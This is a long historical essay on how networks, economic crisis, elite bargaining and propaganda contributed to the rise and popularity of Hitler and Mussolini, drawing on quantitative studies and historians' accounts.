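Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, found that people joined the Nazi party at higher rates in towns with more clubs per person. They counted 22,127 clubs in 229 towns and cities, using local directories from the 1920s, and compared the counts with a sample of Nazi membership cards. In towns with more clubs per person than the median, about 35 of every 1,000 inhabitants joined between 1925 and January 1933, compared with 28 in the other towns. The pattern held for military associations, but also for choirs, chess clubs and animal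 breeders' societies.

Clubs put people who distrusted the Nazis in regular contact with a Nazi they already liked. Emil Wissner, a salesman in the university town of Marburg, had belonged to gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the party in 1929 and recruited many of his fellow club members. Another man recalled that he had thought the Nazis were criminals until he learned that a calm, quiet colleague he admired was one of their local leaders. Bernhard Rust, the party's leader in Hannover, called personal canvassing "the movement's most effective weapon" and told branch leaders to look for recruits among members' relatives and colleagues.

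The party turned these contacts into an organization through local branches in more than 1,000 places. The branches collected dues, recruited members and held political and social events. In towns with no branch, a single member often started one. Satyanath and colleagues cite earlier research which found that members who belonged to at least four associations were 18 times as likely to succeed at this as those who belonged to none.

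Towns with more clubs per person also gave the Nazis more votes. In 1928, when the party averaged 3.4% of the vote in these towns, its share was about 0.9 percentage points higher in a town one standard deviation above average in clubs per person. The coefficients imply a difference of about 1.4 points in both 1930 and 1933. Statistically, party membership accounted for 86% of the link between clubs and votes in 1928 but only 46% in March 1933, so personal recruitment apparently mattered most while the party was small. Both percentages may be too high, however, because places where the Nazis were popular for other reasons would have had more members and more voters.

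Sociable towns might have differed in other ways that favored the Nazis. Satyanath and colleagues answer that club life in the 1920s went back largely to the revolution of 1848, whose supporters wanted parliamentary government and civil rights. Places with that tradition seem unlikely to have been naturally sympathetic to Hitler. In comparisons within the same German state, however, the link falls by about half and is only marginally significant.

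In states with stable governments, Nazi membership did not grow faster in towns with more clubs. Other parties did not benefit from clubs as the Nazis did, so a dense social network did not automatically strengthen whoever opposed the government. Towns where Hitler spoke more often did not have significantly more people joining the Nazi party.

### If discontent was common, why was there only one Hitler?

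Someone who credits Hitler's rise to persuasion can object, as the writer Scott Alexander has, that discontent is common while Hitler was exceptional. Many countries had mass unemployment and resentful citizens in the 1930s, but few had anything like the Nazi surge.

The local studies give no direct way to rank the Depression against Hitler as causes of the Nazi gain. Danat was present in 46% of the cities that Doerr and colleagues examined, so an extra 2.9 points in those cities comes to about 1.3 points across all of them, out of an average Nazi gain of 17.2 points. The rest includes the nationwide effects of both the Depression and Hitler's fame. Selb and Munzert's study of his speeches could not measure the nationwide effect of his fame either.

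Comparing countries can help, because the slump was much deeper in some than in others. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) studied 171 elections in 28 countries between the wars. Parties that wanted to overthrow the political system won less than 4% of the vote on average in the last election before the Depression, and almost 11% in their best election afterward. Choosing each party's best result exaggerates the rise somewhat. But the far right also did better where the economy had shrunk more, and the total decline over several years mattered more than the decline in a single year.

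Although discontent may have been common, the Depression helped the far right most in countries that had little experience of democracy, had lost the First World War, and had electoral systems that let small parties into parliament. Germany met all three conditions, which was uncommon. The United States, the only other major industrial country with a comparably severe slump, had been a democracy for much longer and had fought on the winning side. In Ireland and Norway, extremist parties stayed small.

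The importance of the electoral system is disputed. The historian Richard Evans, whom Galofré-Vilà and colleagues cite, thinks other voting rules might have given the Nazis more seats.

The far right also made large gains in Romania, Hungary, Austria and Belgium, so a fascist surge did not require Hitler. But this doesn't explain why the German surge was so large. Among countries where large landowners had been politically powerful before 1914, including Germany, fascist parties averaged about 9% of the vote after 1929. The Nazis won four times that share in July 1932. With only 28 countries to compare, researchers can't tell how much of the difference came from Germany's unusual combination of troubles and how much from its unusual leader.

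Hitler's rivals within Germany make a better comparison, because they faced the same crisis. The most important was the German National People's Party (DNVP), which shared many of the Nazis' views. In 1928 it won 14.2% of the vote, more than five times the Nazis' share. In September 1930, with unemployment rising fast, its share fell to 7%. The crisis therefore did not help every nationalist party, and anyone who offers a purely structural explanation has to account for the DNVP losing half its support.

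Disagreement over how to deal with Brüning weakened the DNVP, as did its lack of oratory. The party's leader, Alfred Hugenberg, and his followers voted against Brüning's first austerity decree, while a group around Count Westarp supported it and left to found a new party. The Nazis had no such difficulty, since they had attacked austerity from the start. Goebbels wrote in his diary that the DNVP's quarrel was "all grist to our mill".

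Its failure therefore shows that voters' choice of party mattered, but not that Hitler's speeches decided that choice. Hitler's being the only one to succeed is also weaker evidence of his persuasive power than it seems. Once angry nationalists began to gather behind one party, its rivals were likely to shrink, and whoever led the winning party would have seemed unique in hindsight. Without Hitler, much of the same vote might still have gone to the far right, but split among several parties. Three parties with 12% each would have had a much weaker claim to the chancellorship than one with 37%.

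### Hitler as party builder

This points to skill in organizing, which has little to do with swaying crowds. According to Satyanath and colleagues, Hitler and his associates saw from the party's early days that building an organization was crucial to taking power. By January 1933 the party had 850,000 members, about as many as the Social Democrats and nearly three times as many as the Communists. Men like Wissner did most of the recruiting, but they needed the party to stay united.

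Hitler did a good deal to keep the Nazi party together. In February 1926, while Bavaria still barred him from speaking in public, he called the party's leaders to a closed meeting in Bamberg and overruled a northern group that wanted a more socialist program. In December 1932, Gregor Strasser, who ran the party's organization, resigned while General Kurt von Schleicher was trying to win over its moderates. Hitler kept the other leaders loyal, and the party did not split as the DNVP had.

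Persuasion played a part in both episodes, but the audience was a few dozen men who already belonged to the movement and owed their positions in it to Hitler. No statistical study has measured the effect of this persuasion, but it could have been large, because a split might have lost the party votes across the country.

A united party also had power that did not come from votes. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, and the Nazis' paramilitary force had grown far larger. Satyanath and colleagues cite a war game in which the army concluded that the Nazi force had a good chance of defeating it in a civil war. Schleicher approached the moderates because he believed the army could not suppress the Nazis by force.

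## How Hitler and Mussolini were handed office

Hitler and Mussolini each took office through an elite bargain, a deal among politicians, officials or other power holders that gives a leader office without a popular majority. Neither had won a majority in a free election, and neither overthrew a government by force. In Germany the bargaining lasted from the summer of 1932 to January 1933, and Hitler's position was weakening for much of that time.

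### Germany, from the November election to 30 January 1933

A handful of men could decide who governed Germany because parliament was deadlocked. Since 1930 chancellors had relied on emergency decrees that President Hindenburg signed. By the middle of 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held a majority of the seats, so they could block any government but would never form one together. *The Death of Democracy* (Hett, 2018) argues that the deadlock gave a small group of leaders unusual power and made their personal aims and quirks far more important.

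Schleicher, the army's main political lobbyist, had two reasons for wanting the Nazis in government, according to Beck and Jones in *The Nazi Seizure of Power in Historical and Historiographical Perspective*. He expected the responsibilities of government to moderate them, as they had moderated the Social Democrats, and he wanted the party's popularity to give conservatives the public backing they needed to rewrite the constitution. But neither he nor Hindenburg wanted Hitler as chancellor. On 13 August 1932 Hindenburg asked Hitler to serve as vice-chancellor under Papen. According to a New York Review of Books essay on three histories of the period, Hitler demanded one-party rule instead, and the meeting ended in less than twenty minutes.

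The Nazis lost ground in the November election, while the Communists gained almost 700,000 votes and the DNVP 800,000. In *Takeover*, Timothy Ryback considers Hitler's movement "essentially bankrupt, not only financially but also politically" by mid-November. A year of constant campaigning had left the party deep in debt, and after the defeat it could not raise new money. The storm troopers, the party's paramilitaries, were impatient for action, and Strasser urged Hitler to settle for a share of power.

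Hindenburg offered Hitler a coalition with a majority in parliament, but Hitler insisted on governing by decree. Hindenburg refused. One reason he gave was that such a cabinet would "perforce develop into a party dictatorship," according to the reply quoted in *President von Hindenburg Refuses to Give Adolph Hitler Chancellorship*, a JTA news report from the time.

Hindenburg then made Schleicher chancellor. Schleicher offered Strasser the vice-chancellorship, either to draw away part of the Nazi delegation or, as Jones argues, only to strengthen the party's moderates. The plan failed when Strasser resigned his party posts. Schleicher also approached Catholic and trade union leaders, without success.

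Papen, whom Schleicher had pushed out of the chancellorship, wanted revenge. On 4 January 1933 he met Hitler at the Cologne house of Kurt von Schröder, a banker who sympathized with the Nazis. According to the editors' introduction to *Banker Kurt Baron von Schröder's Report on a Meeting*, Papen hoped to become chancellor again with Nazi support, and Hitler badly needed a success because his party and the storm troopers seemed in danger of breaking up. They did not agree on who would be chancellor, but Schröder raised the limit on what the party could borrow. In mid-January the Nazis won back half of their November losses in an election in the small state of Lippe.

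Over the following weeks Papen accepted that Hitler would be chancellor and met Hindenburg several times, in meetings that the president's son Oskar helped to arrange. Parliament was due to meet on 31 January, and Schleicher had no majority, so he asked Hindenburg to dissolve it without calling new elections. Hindenburg refused, citing Schleicher's own earlier warning that suspending the constitution could start a civil war. In a 1945 statement published in German History in Documents and Images, Hindenburg's chief of staff, Otto Meissner, dated Schleicher's resignation to 28 January.

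Two days later Hitler took office with only two other Nazis in his cabinet. Papen became vice-chancellor and took charge of Prussia, Hugenberg of the DNVP took over economic policy, and conservatives held most of the other posts.

### Why containment failed

Papen wrote of Hitler, "We have hired him." Hindenburg had chosen the defense and foreign ministers himself, and conservatives far outnumbered Nazis in the cabinet. Many of the new government's opponents expected Hitler to fail. Friedrich Stampfer, editor of the main Social Democratic newspaper, predicted that the government would last three weeks.

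The conservatives who put Hitler in office overlooked the police. Hermann Göring, one of the two other Nazi ministers, also became interior minister of Prussia, which had three-fifths of Germany's people and a police force of 50,000. In late February the government made another 50,000 men from the storm troopers, the SS and a conservative veterans' league auxiliary police there. After fire destroyed the parliament building on 27 February, Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that let Hitler's government imprison opponents without trial and take over the state governments.

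Even so, the Nazis and their partners won only about 52% of the vote in March. The Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, required a two-thirds majority in parliament, so he needed the Catholic Center Party's votes. Its chairman, Ludwig Kaas, helped persuade most of its deputies to support the act. Beck and Jones attribute Kaas's decision partly to fear of Nazi violence and partly to a belief that patriots should unite. Hitler now controlled the police, which gave him a means of pressure he had lacked in January.

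The conservatives had little time to correct their mistake. According to The Jerusalem Post's review of *Takeover*, Hugenberg was still quarreling with Hitler as they waited to take the oath, and told a friend the next day that he had made "the biggest mistake of my life."

### Mussolini's route to office

Mussolini came to power with far less electoral support than Hitler. He founded the fascist movement in March 1919, and it won no seats in that year's election. He was already an experienced propagandist. *War, Socialism, and the Rise of Fascism* (Acemoglu, De Feo and colleagues, 2022) credits him and his newspaper with a crucial part in the campaign that brought Italy into the First World War in 1915. Yet after the 1919 defeat, many members left, local branches closed, and people doubted his ability to lead.

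Fear of the Socialists revived the fascist movement. The Socialists had won 32.3% of the vote in 1919 on a program of Russian-style revolution. In September 1920 workers occupied factories across the country, and in local elections later that year the Socialists increased the number of municipalities they controlled from 300 to 2,100. Mussolini turned the fascists into an anti-socialist force, and landowners began to fund it. In February 1921 the prefect of Pavia, the national government's representative there, reported that the local landowners' association was paying the fascists large sums for protection against peasant strikes.

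The fascist squads also depended on the state's complicity. Some got their weapons from army depots. In Bologna in November 1920, fascists killed ten socialists after the Socialists won the local election, and the prefect responded by dissolving the elected council. Fascists then used the same method elsewhere. One historian lists 2,120 violent acts by fascists up to October 1922, including 709 killings.

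Giovanni Giolitti, the liberal prime minister, included the fascists in his National Bloc for the election of May 1921, hoping to use them against the left. The fascists won about 35 of the 535 seats. The Socialists kept most of their seats, and Giolitti, unable to form a majority, resigned.

In late October 1922 about 25,000 fascists gathered for a march on Rome. Prime Minister Luigi Facta wanted to declare martial law and send in troops, but King Victor Emmanuel III refused to sign the order, and Facta resigned. On 29 October the king asked Mussolini to form a government, which included Liberal and Catholic ministers. Fascist lists won over 65% of the vote only in 1924, after a change in the electoral law and years of violence against the opposition.

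Hitler's attempt to seize power, in Munich in November 1923, ended when police and soldiers loyal to the government opened fire. After that he ruled out violence against the state. The comparison with Italy suggests that the king's decision mattered a great deal, though the Italian fascists were much stronger in 1922 than the Nazis a year later.

### How much the fear of socialism mattered

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated how much the Socialist surge of 1919 contributed to the rise of fascism. Simply comparing places with many and few Socialist voters would be misleading, because strongly left-wing towns had fewer people who might support the fascists. The researchers needed a factor that raised the Socialist vote more or less by chance.

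The researchers used the deaths of ordinary infantrymen in the war. The Socialists had opposed the war, so towns that lost more men voted for them in larger numbers, and a town's losses depended largely on luck in battle. Across 5,775 municipalities, these deaths were not significantly related to 16 earlier characteristics, including literacy, strikes and the Socialist vote of 1913. The researchers estimate that without these deaths, the Socialists' vote share in 1919 would have been about 6.5 percentage points lower.

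The table's last column shows how much of each outcome they associate with the Socialists' 15.6-point gain between 1913 and 1919.

| Measure of fascism | Average | Associated with the Socialist gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violent acts per 1,000 people, 1920–22 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| Municipalities with a fascist branch, 1921 | 14.5% | 7.9 points |
| Fascist vote, 1921 | 5.1% | 1.3 points |
| Fascist vote, 1924 | 61.9% | 8 points |

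The Socialist surge can therefore account for most of the violence but only a small part of the 1924 vote. Acemoglu and colleagues say in their introduction that it explains about a quarter of the rise in the fascist vote up to 1924. Their estimates support that fraction for 1921, but the fraction for 1924 is about an eighth.

The 1921 estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% range that just reaches zero. Without the method based on war deaths, the 1919 Socialist vote has almost no relation to the later fascist vote. The results would be wrong if the deaths had helped the fascists in some other way, such as by making returning soldiers more nationalistic, but Acemoglu and colleagues found no consistent support for fascism among veterans. War deaths had no clear effect on fascism where the Socialists were weak, as expected if the Socialist threat was the cause. When the researchers used drought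 and the influenza epidemic instead of war deaths, the results pointed the same way for the 1924 vote but were weak or absent for most other measures.

The Catholic party and the older right-wing parties lost 2.16 million votes between 1919 and 1924, which could account for almost half of the fascist total of 4.67 million. Contemporary accounts suggest that many younger voters also supported the fascists. The Socialists lost 780,000 votes. Even if all of those votes had gone to the fascists, they would have made up only about 17% of the fascist total, so there is little sign that Mussolini converted socialists on a large scale. Many socialists who stayed home in 1924 were probably afraid to vote.

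The study also has evidence that landowners played a part, as the Socialist surge had a stronger effect on fascist violence, party branches and the 1921 vote where they had an association. Acemoglu and colleagues advise more caution about this result because places with such associations may have differed in other ways.

This study has no measure of the effect of Mussolini's speeches or articles. But he was presumably about as persuasive in 1919, when his movement won nothing, as he was two years later. In between, he changed his message, and frightened landowners gave him money and a use for his squads.

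### The thesis that established politicians open the door

Several political scientists argue more generally that democracy depends partly on established parties and their leaders. In *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017), Daniel Ziblatt argues that democracy was more secure where conservatives had strong parties, because these could win elections and control their own radicals. In *How Democracies Die* (2018), Steven Levitsky and Ziblatt describe established politicians as gatekeepers who can shut a demagogue out or bring him in through an alliance, as Giolitti and Papen did. In *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), Larry Bartels finds that European public opinion has changed too little to explain recent threats to democracy there, and he holds political leaders responsible.

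The appointments of Hitler and Mussolini fit this thesis but can't test it, because elites let both men into office. Cases in which elites refused are more informative. Hindenburg turned Hitler down in August and November 1932, and by the end of the year the Nazi Party was in serious trouble. Levitsky and Ziblatt also cite Belgium, where the Catholic Party backed a prime minister from outside its ranks in 1937 to defeat Léon Degrelle, the leader of the far-right Rex party. Rex then declined, but it had won only about 11% of the vote in 1936, so it was far easier to exclude than the Nazis were.

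The size of a movement also affects whether politicians want to offer its leader office. Hett writes that support from about a third of the electorate could never have put Hitler in power by itself, but that the conservatives around Hindenburg sought him out because they had almost no popular support of their own. The historian Peter Fritzsche, whose *Hitler's First Hundred Days* is also discussed in The New York Review of Books, likewise argues that the conservatives needed the Nazis to destroy the republic and the Nazis needed the conservatives to get into office. Nobody would have offered Hitler the chancellorship in 1928, when his party was still on the fringe. Mussolini had few seats in 1922, but his squads controlled large parts of the countryside.

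The thesis also explains the choice of Hitler better than it explains the end of German democracy. In July 1932 more than half of the voters backed either the Nazis or the Communists, both of which wanted a dictatorship, so the threat to democracy came from voters as well as from the top. The men around Hindenburg also wanted an authoritarian government, and if they had kept Hitler out, the result might have been military rule.

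Historians disagree about how much room for choice there was. George Mosse thought that Hitler, or someone like him, would probably have come to power even without the Depression, because hostility to liberalism ran so deep in German culture. Henry Ashby Turner took nearly the opposite view in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power*. As Beck and Jones summarize him, the Nazi party was close to collapse until the Cologne meeting, and Schleicher could still have stopped Hitler after it. Karl Dietrich Bracher took a position in between, arguing that economic conflict and political paralysis broke the system down, and that the paralysis then gave individual decisions much more weight than usual. Bracher's account best explains why a quarrel between Papen and Schleicher could matter so much, when Papen's grudge would have been unimportant in a country with a working parliament.

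### Whether the bargain was persuasion

If Hitler took office by winning over a few powerful men, his talent for persuasion may have mattered even though his speeches moved few votes. This possibility also matters for an AI that could talk to officials instead of crowds. Hitler had some of the skills needed. Hett describes him as a good actor with an uncanny sense of what people felt and wanted to hear.

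He had several chances to use those skills on Hindenburg, and the outcome changed only when the terms did.

| Talks | What Hitler demanded | Hindenburg's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 1932 | Chancellorship and one-party rule | Offered the vice-chancellorship |
| November 1932 | Chancellorship, governing by decree | Offered a coalition with a parliamentary majority |
| January 1933 | Chancellorship in a mostly conservative cabinet | Appointed him |

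The best evidence that Hitler charmed anyone in this circle concerns Oskar von Hindenburg, who talked with him privately in late January. Meissner, in *Otto Meissner, Staatssekretär im Büro des Reichspräsidenten, über die Geschehnisse*, the German text of his 1945 statement, said he had the impression that Hitler had put Oskar under his spell. This could have mattered, because Oskar was one of his father's most influential advisers. But Meissner had favored Hitler's appointment too, and after the war he had good reason to blame it on someone else's weakness. He was also guessing what happened in that conversation, where Hitler could have made threats or offers.

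There is a better case that Hitler deceived the conservatives, although he had hardly hidden his aims. In January he agreed to share power, but within days of taking office he had Hindenburg's consent to new elections and restrictions on the press and public meetings. He evidently never meant to be a junior partner. But according to the publisher's summary of *53 Days* (Ryback, 2026), Hitler had told Germany's highest court in September 1930 how he planned to destroy the republic by democratic means. Hindenburg had predicted a party dictatorship two months before he made Hitler chancellor. The conservatives had the information they needed but thought they could control the consequences.

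They also had their own reasons to want the deal. Papen wanted revenge and a return to power, and he proposed a joint government at the Cologne meeting. Hugenberg got control of the economy. In *Bankier Kurt Freiherr von Schröder berichtet über ein Treffen*, the German version of his account, Schröder said that businessmen generally wanted a strong leader who would form a lasting government. Hitler could offer these men a mass following, and his storm troopers made it risky to leave him out. DellaVigna and Gentzkow do not count payment or coercion as persuasion, and by that standard much of what happened in January 1933 was bargaining.

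The conservatives' contempt for Hitler is further evidence that he had not charmed them. Hindenburg called him "the Bohemian private", and Papen expected to corner him within months. Stampfer and many others also underestimated Hitler, although he had never tried to win them over.

Persuasion probably did matter in the last weeks, but most of it came from insiders. Hindenburg changed his mind between November and the end of January, and the people who helped persuade him were mainly Papen, Oskar and Meissner. None of them was known as an orator, but they had his trust and regular access to him, and Papen could present a cabinet that seemed to answer his November objections.

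The evidence on Italy is thinner. The king's reasons for refusing martial law remain disputed, and Mussolini was not in Rome to persuade him. Giolitti's decision of 1921 is easier to explain, since he wanted a broad coalition against the left and expected the fascists to serve it.

Hitler's main personal contribution to the German bargain was refusing to accept anything less than the chancellorship. Fritzsche thinks he held out because he understood that the conservatives could not do without him. But Hitler was also lucky that Papen sought an ally when he did, since by Turner's account holding out had nearly ruined the Nazi party by the start of January.

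## Hitler's popularity in power and the successes behind it

Most Germans did not yet support Hitler when he took office, and even in the semi-competitive election of March 1933 his party won less than half of the vote. Kershaw (1985), in *The Hitler Myth*, argues that Hitler then won over most of the people who had not voted for him and stayed remarkably popular for almost a decade. In the same years, unemployment fell and Germany undid most of the peace settlement of 1919, so these successes, as well as oratory and propaganda, might explain the change.

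### A leader more popular than his party

Kershaw uses "Hitler myth" to mean a heroic image that credited Hitler with qualities and motives he mostly did not have. Hitler and Goebbels created part of this image deliberately. In 1925 Hitler commissioned photographs of himself miming gestures to a recording of his speeches so he could improve his hold over audiences. Kershaw (2018) recounts in *Der Hitler Mythos* that Hitler avoided being seen in glasses or playing a sport he was bad at. Hitler also thought staying single helped him with women voters, and Goebbels presented it as a sacrifice for the nation. In 1941 Goebbels called the creation of the myth his greatest propaganda achievement.

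The wish for a strong leader was older than Hitler. Between 1900 and 1910 Germans put up about 500 towers in honor of Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who had unified the country. In 1912 Heinrich Claß, who led a nationalist pressure group, published a book calling for a strong leader, and it went through five editions in two years. By the early 1930s many people had lost faith in the political system, and the idea of a single rescuer had moved from the nationalist right into mainstream politics.

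The image also separated Hitler from his party. Local Nazi officials, the "little Hitlers", had a reputation for corruption, arrogance and hypocrisy, and people blamed them for everyday troubles. Many assumed that Hitler didn't know how these officials behaved and would step in if he did, a belief summed up as "if only the Führer knew". Propaganda encouraged this, but the historian Martin Broszat, introducing Kershaw's first study, *Der Hitler-Mythos* (1980), stressed that ordinary people also helped create the idealized image. By idealizing Hitler, someone who hated the local party boss could go on believing in the government as a whole.

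### Measuring opinion without polls

Nazi Germany had no free opinion polls and, after March 1933, no free elections, so the often repeated claim that 90% of Germans supported Hitler does not come from any survey. Kershaw mentions "nine in ten" as someone else's bold claim, and says that historians can't put a number on Hitler's popularity at any point in the dictatorship. The historian Hans-Ulrich Wehler thought the regime might have won 95% in a free election in 1940, an estimate that Longerich (2025) treats as speculation in *Unwillige Volksgenossen*, a history of the public mood under the Nazis.

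In November 1933 the Nazi list, the only one on the ballot, received 92% of the vote, and in August 1934 89.9% of voters approved making Hitler president as well as chancellor. But according to *Highway to Hitler* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2026), storm troopers guarded the voting booths at the 1933 vote, and people who opposed the list could only spoil their ballots. Even so, 36.5% of those who voted in Lübeck refused to support it. The national totals therefore can't show how many people supported Hitler, though differences between towns may still partly reflect differences in support.

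Most of what historians know about Hitler's popularity comes from secret reports on the public mood, which the police, state officials, judges and the party compiled for their superiors. During the war the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, had about 30,000 part-time informants. Tim Kirk, in *Workers and Nazis in Hitler's Homeland*, points out that opinion under such tight control is no real guide to support for the regime. People were careful about what they said, above all about Hitler, and officials were afraid of annoying their superiors.

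Some of the reports were also circular. In 1935 the Hildesheim Gestapo cited the crowd at a harvest festival that Hitler attended as the best proof that the mass of the people supported him. Göring stopped the Prussian Gestapo's reports in 1936 because he found them too negative. On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, Hitler told party officials not to report bad morale in their districts. The SD's main series of reports ended in 1943 after Goebbels also complained that they were too negative.

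The exiled leaders of the Social Democratic Party, known as Sopade, had the opposite bias. From 1934 to 1940 they published monthly reports based on accounts from party comrades inside Germany. They wanted to counter Nazi propaganda abroad and tended to overestimate the opposition within Germany. Kershaw therefore gives weight to their repeated admissions that Hitler was popular even among workers who were clearly not Nazis. He also notes that critical remarks about Hitler became more common in the regime's own reports from the middle of the war. If officials could pass on such remarks then, their rarity in the 1930s is probably some evidence that criticism was less common.

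Longerich, who used about 5,000 of the reports, is more skeptical. Many of them open with an assurance that the people support the regime, then list complaints about wages, farm incomes, the treatment of the churches, local party officials and the danger of war. He trusts the complaints more because officials in different regions and agencies recorded the same ones independently. Praise for Hitler mostly appears alongside criticism of his subordinates, and Longerich suspects that "if only the Führer knew" was often just a safe way to complain. He thinks most Germans did not share the regime's central aims and went along mainly out of passivity.

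That is a strong objection to treating the reports as polls, but it does not show that Hitler was unpopular. A man could grumble about his wages, dread a war and still admire Hitler. Some of the evidence comes from people the Gestapo could no longer reach. Kershaw mentions that surprisingly large numbers of German prisoners of war in the west said until the end that they believed in Hitler, though their fellow prisoners may have been listening.

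Surveys after the war also suggest that Hitler had been popular. In 1948, according to Troy Media, 57% of adults in West Germany said that National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out. In 1955, Voigtländer and Voth report, almost half of Germans thought Hitler would have been one of the greatest German statesmen if not for the war. Neither survey shows what these people thought in 1938, but fear of the Nazis can't explain their answers. Hitler was very probably popular with a broad public in the late 1930s, and more popular than his party, but nobody knows by how much.

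Researchers have also looked for traces of opinion in private decisions. *Volkes Stimme*, a book by the historian Götz Aly and his students, uses death notices, the number of people leaving the churches, and how often parents named their sons Adolf, Horst or Hermann. A review in Lernen aus der Geschichte (2009) adds savings rates to the list. These measures don't rely on frightened witnesses, but parents may have chosen a name because it was fashionable or would please an employer. The records are also patchy. *Margarete and Sulamith under the Swastika*, a study of girls' names, explains that Germany has no central annual count of popular names and that the war damaged or destroyed many archives.

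Party membership is better documented. Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026) found in *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism* that as the party grew, its members became more like the wider population in occupation, age and religion. New members also tended to come from the families, workplaces and communities of earlier ones, much as they had in the clubs of the 1920s. Bosshart told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that people joined in separate waves. The party clearly reached further into society over time, but membership also had practical advantages, so the figures do not show how many members were believers.

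### Who got the credit

Kershaw ties Hitler's rising popularity to a series of events, the first of them domestic. In the spring of 1933 Hitler gained support by brutally suppressing the Communists and Social Democrats, and in June 1934 he gained more by having the leaders of the storm troopers (the SA) murdered. Many people had come to loathe the SA as rowdy and corrupt, so the killings were hugely popular, as even opponents of the regime admitted. Meanwhile unemployment fell from about 6 million when Hitler took office to 2.5 million by the middle of 1934.

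Later the gains came mostly from foreign policy. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which the peace settlement had demilitarized. In 1938 he annexed Austria and then the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Many Germans feared another war, and each of these moves succeeded without one. Kershaw thinks these successes won Hitler support in every section of the population. His popularity peaked in 1940, after the army defeated France within weeks, which it had failed to do in four years of the First World War.

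Almost any government would have gained popularity from such a record. Propaganda added to the gain by crediting Hitler personally and hiding the harm. The table compares four parts of the image Kershaw describes with what they concealed.

| Hitler's image | Events behind it | What it concealed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcer of law and order | Murder of the SA leaders, 1934 | The purge was a massacre that strengthened the army and the SS |
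| Creator of the economic recovery | Fall in unemployment from 1933 | Industrial workers' living standards stayed at Depression levels until 1936 |
| Protector of the churches | Settlement of disputes over bishops and crucifixes | His own party had started the disputes |
| Man of peace | Rhineland, Austria, Sudetenland | He was working toward a war of conquest |

Industrial workers were the least convinced by the economic part of Hitler's image, because they knew their own wages and hours. The middle class, which gained most from the boom, was the most devoted to him. Propaganda about the recovery therefore persuaded people least where it contradicted their own experience.

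Foreign policy was different, because ordinary Germans had no direct knowledge of Hitler's plans. Nor could anyone correct the official account in public, since the regime had jailed or frightened its critics and closed or taken over their newspapers. *Audiences of Nazism* stresses that Germans were well aware that the government controlled the media. But being aware of the censorship did not let them know what the newspapers had left out.

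### The autobahn and the radio

Voigtländer and Voth studied one success for which the regime claimed credit, the building of the autobahn, Germany's high-speed road network. They compared changes in support for the regime across 3,231 towns and cities between the votes of November 1933 and August 1934. These dates are useful because the project employed only about 3,000 people at the first vote and 59,000 at the second. Since the two votes asked different questions, the researchers measured whether each town's support rose or fell relative to that of other towns.

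Support rose more in towns near the road construction sites. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that the construction persuaded 8 to 17% of people who had not supported the regime in November. Planners might have favored places that were already warming to the Nazis, so the researchers also predicted where the roads would have gone if engineers had followed the cheapest route over the terrain between major cities. That method gave similar results.

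The roads can't have done much for these towns. None had opened to traffic by August 1934. The 59,000 jobs equalled less than 2% of the national fall in unemployment, which had begun before the construction did. Unemployment also fell about as fast in cities far from the roads as in those nearby. Support rose by a similar amount where the regime had approved a stretch of road but not yet started work on it. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that the roads won support as a sign of the regime's competence. Goebbels had construction begin in many places at once, which was inefficient but let more people see it. Millions also heard the opening ceremony on the radio.

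Road building raised support especially strongly where radio reception was good, but had almost no effect where there was no reception. The effects of propaganda and visible achievement therefore seem to have depended on each other. Listeners could see work that matched what they heard, while people who saw the work without hearing the broadcasts apparently did not credit the regime with a national recovery.

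The effect was also larger in Catholic areas and in places that had voted for moderate parties. Unlike the antisemitic broadcasts, which worked best where prejudice was already strong, this message seems to have reached people who had been doubtful about the Nazis. It was less effective in former Communist strongholds.

Some of these people may not have changed their minds. A government that could start building motorways in 22 places within a year may have looked too strong to oppose. Voigtländer and Voth consider that less likely because the regime was so popular later on, but Longerich disputes that popularity. The figures are also relative. Across Germany the share voting for the regime fell slightly between the two votes, so road building may have slowed a decline more than it produced new enthusiasm.

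### When the successes stopped

The second half of the war is the best test of how much Hitler's popularity owed to success. Germany had the same leader, the same propaganda minister and the same controlled press as in 1940, but the victories ended. In Kershaw's account, Hitler's standing declined slowly after the army stalled in the Soviet Union in the winter of 1941–42, and sharply after it lost the battle of Stalingrad in early 1943. Many people held Hitler personally responsible for that defeat. They also began to see his earlier successes as steps toward the war, and the stubborn will that propaganda had praised as the main obstacle to peace.

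Goebbels tried to give Hitler a new image by comparing him to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who had held out against a stronger alliance and won, but this did not restore Hitler's popularity. Other events helped him for a while. The bombing of German cities made people hate the Allies, and some hoped for the new weapons he promised as revenge. Loyalty to him rose briefly after a group of officers tried to kill him in July 1944. But on 11 March 1945, when an officer at a war memorial in the Bavarian town of Markt Schellenberg called for a "Sieg Heil" to the Führer, neither the soldiers nor the civilians answered.

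*Regime Loyalty during Wartime*, a recent study, dates the start of the decline earlier. It used language models to search about 600,000 soldiers' obituaries in 260 local newspapers for praise of Hitler, National Socialism or the Fatherland. Such praise began to decline immediately after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, a year and a half before Stalingrad. Language about the soldiers' heroism stayed common throughout the war, so families seem to have kept honoring their dead while praising the cause less.

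Obituaries are an imperfect measure of opinion. At the start of the war families chose the wording themselves, according to Rollins College (2015), but as deaths mounted it became harder to get a notice printed, and the regime wanted to control what the notices said. *Reading Death and Sacrifice in the Berlin Völkischer Beobachter*, a study of the Nazi Party's newspaper, describes a party ruling of April 1942 on which words the notices could use. But official pressure should have kept loyal phrases in, which makes their decline more believable. A more serious problem is that the invasion greatly increased the number of deaths, so the families placing notices in late 1941 may have been less committed to the regime from the start than those of 1940.

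If the earlier date is right, loyalty began to fall while the German army was still advancing, so victories alone were not enough to sustain it. Almost no Germans had died in the triumphs of the 1930s, and France had fallen quickly, but the new campaign killed far more soldiers, and the end of the war was not in sight.

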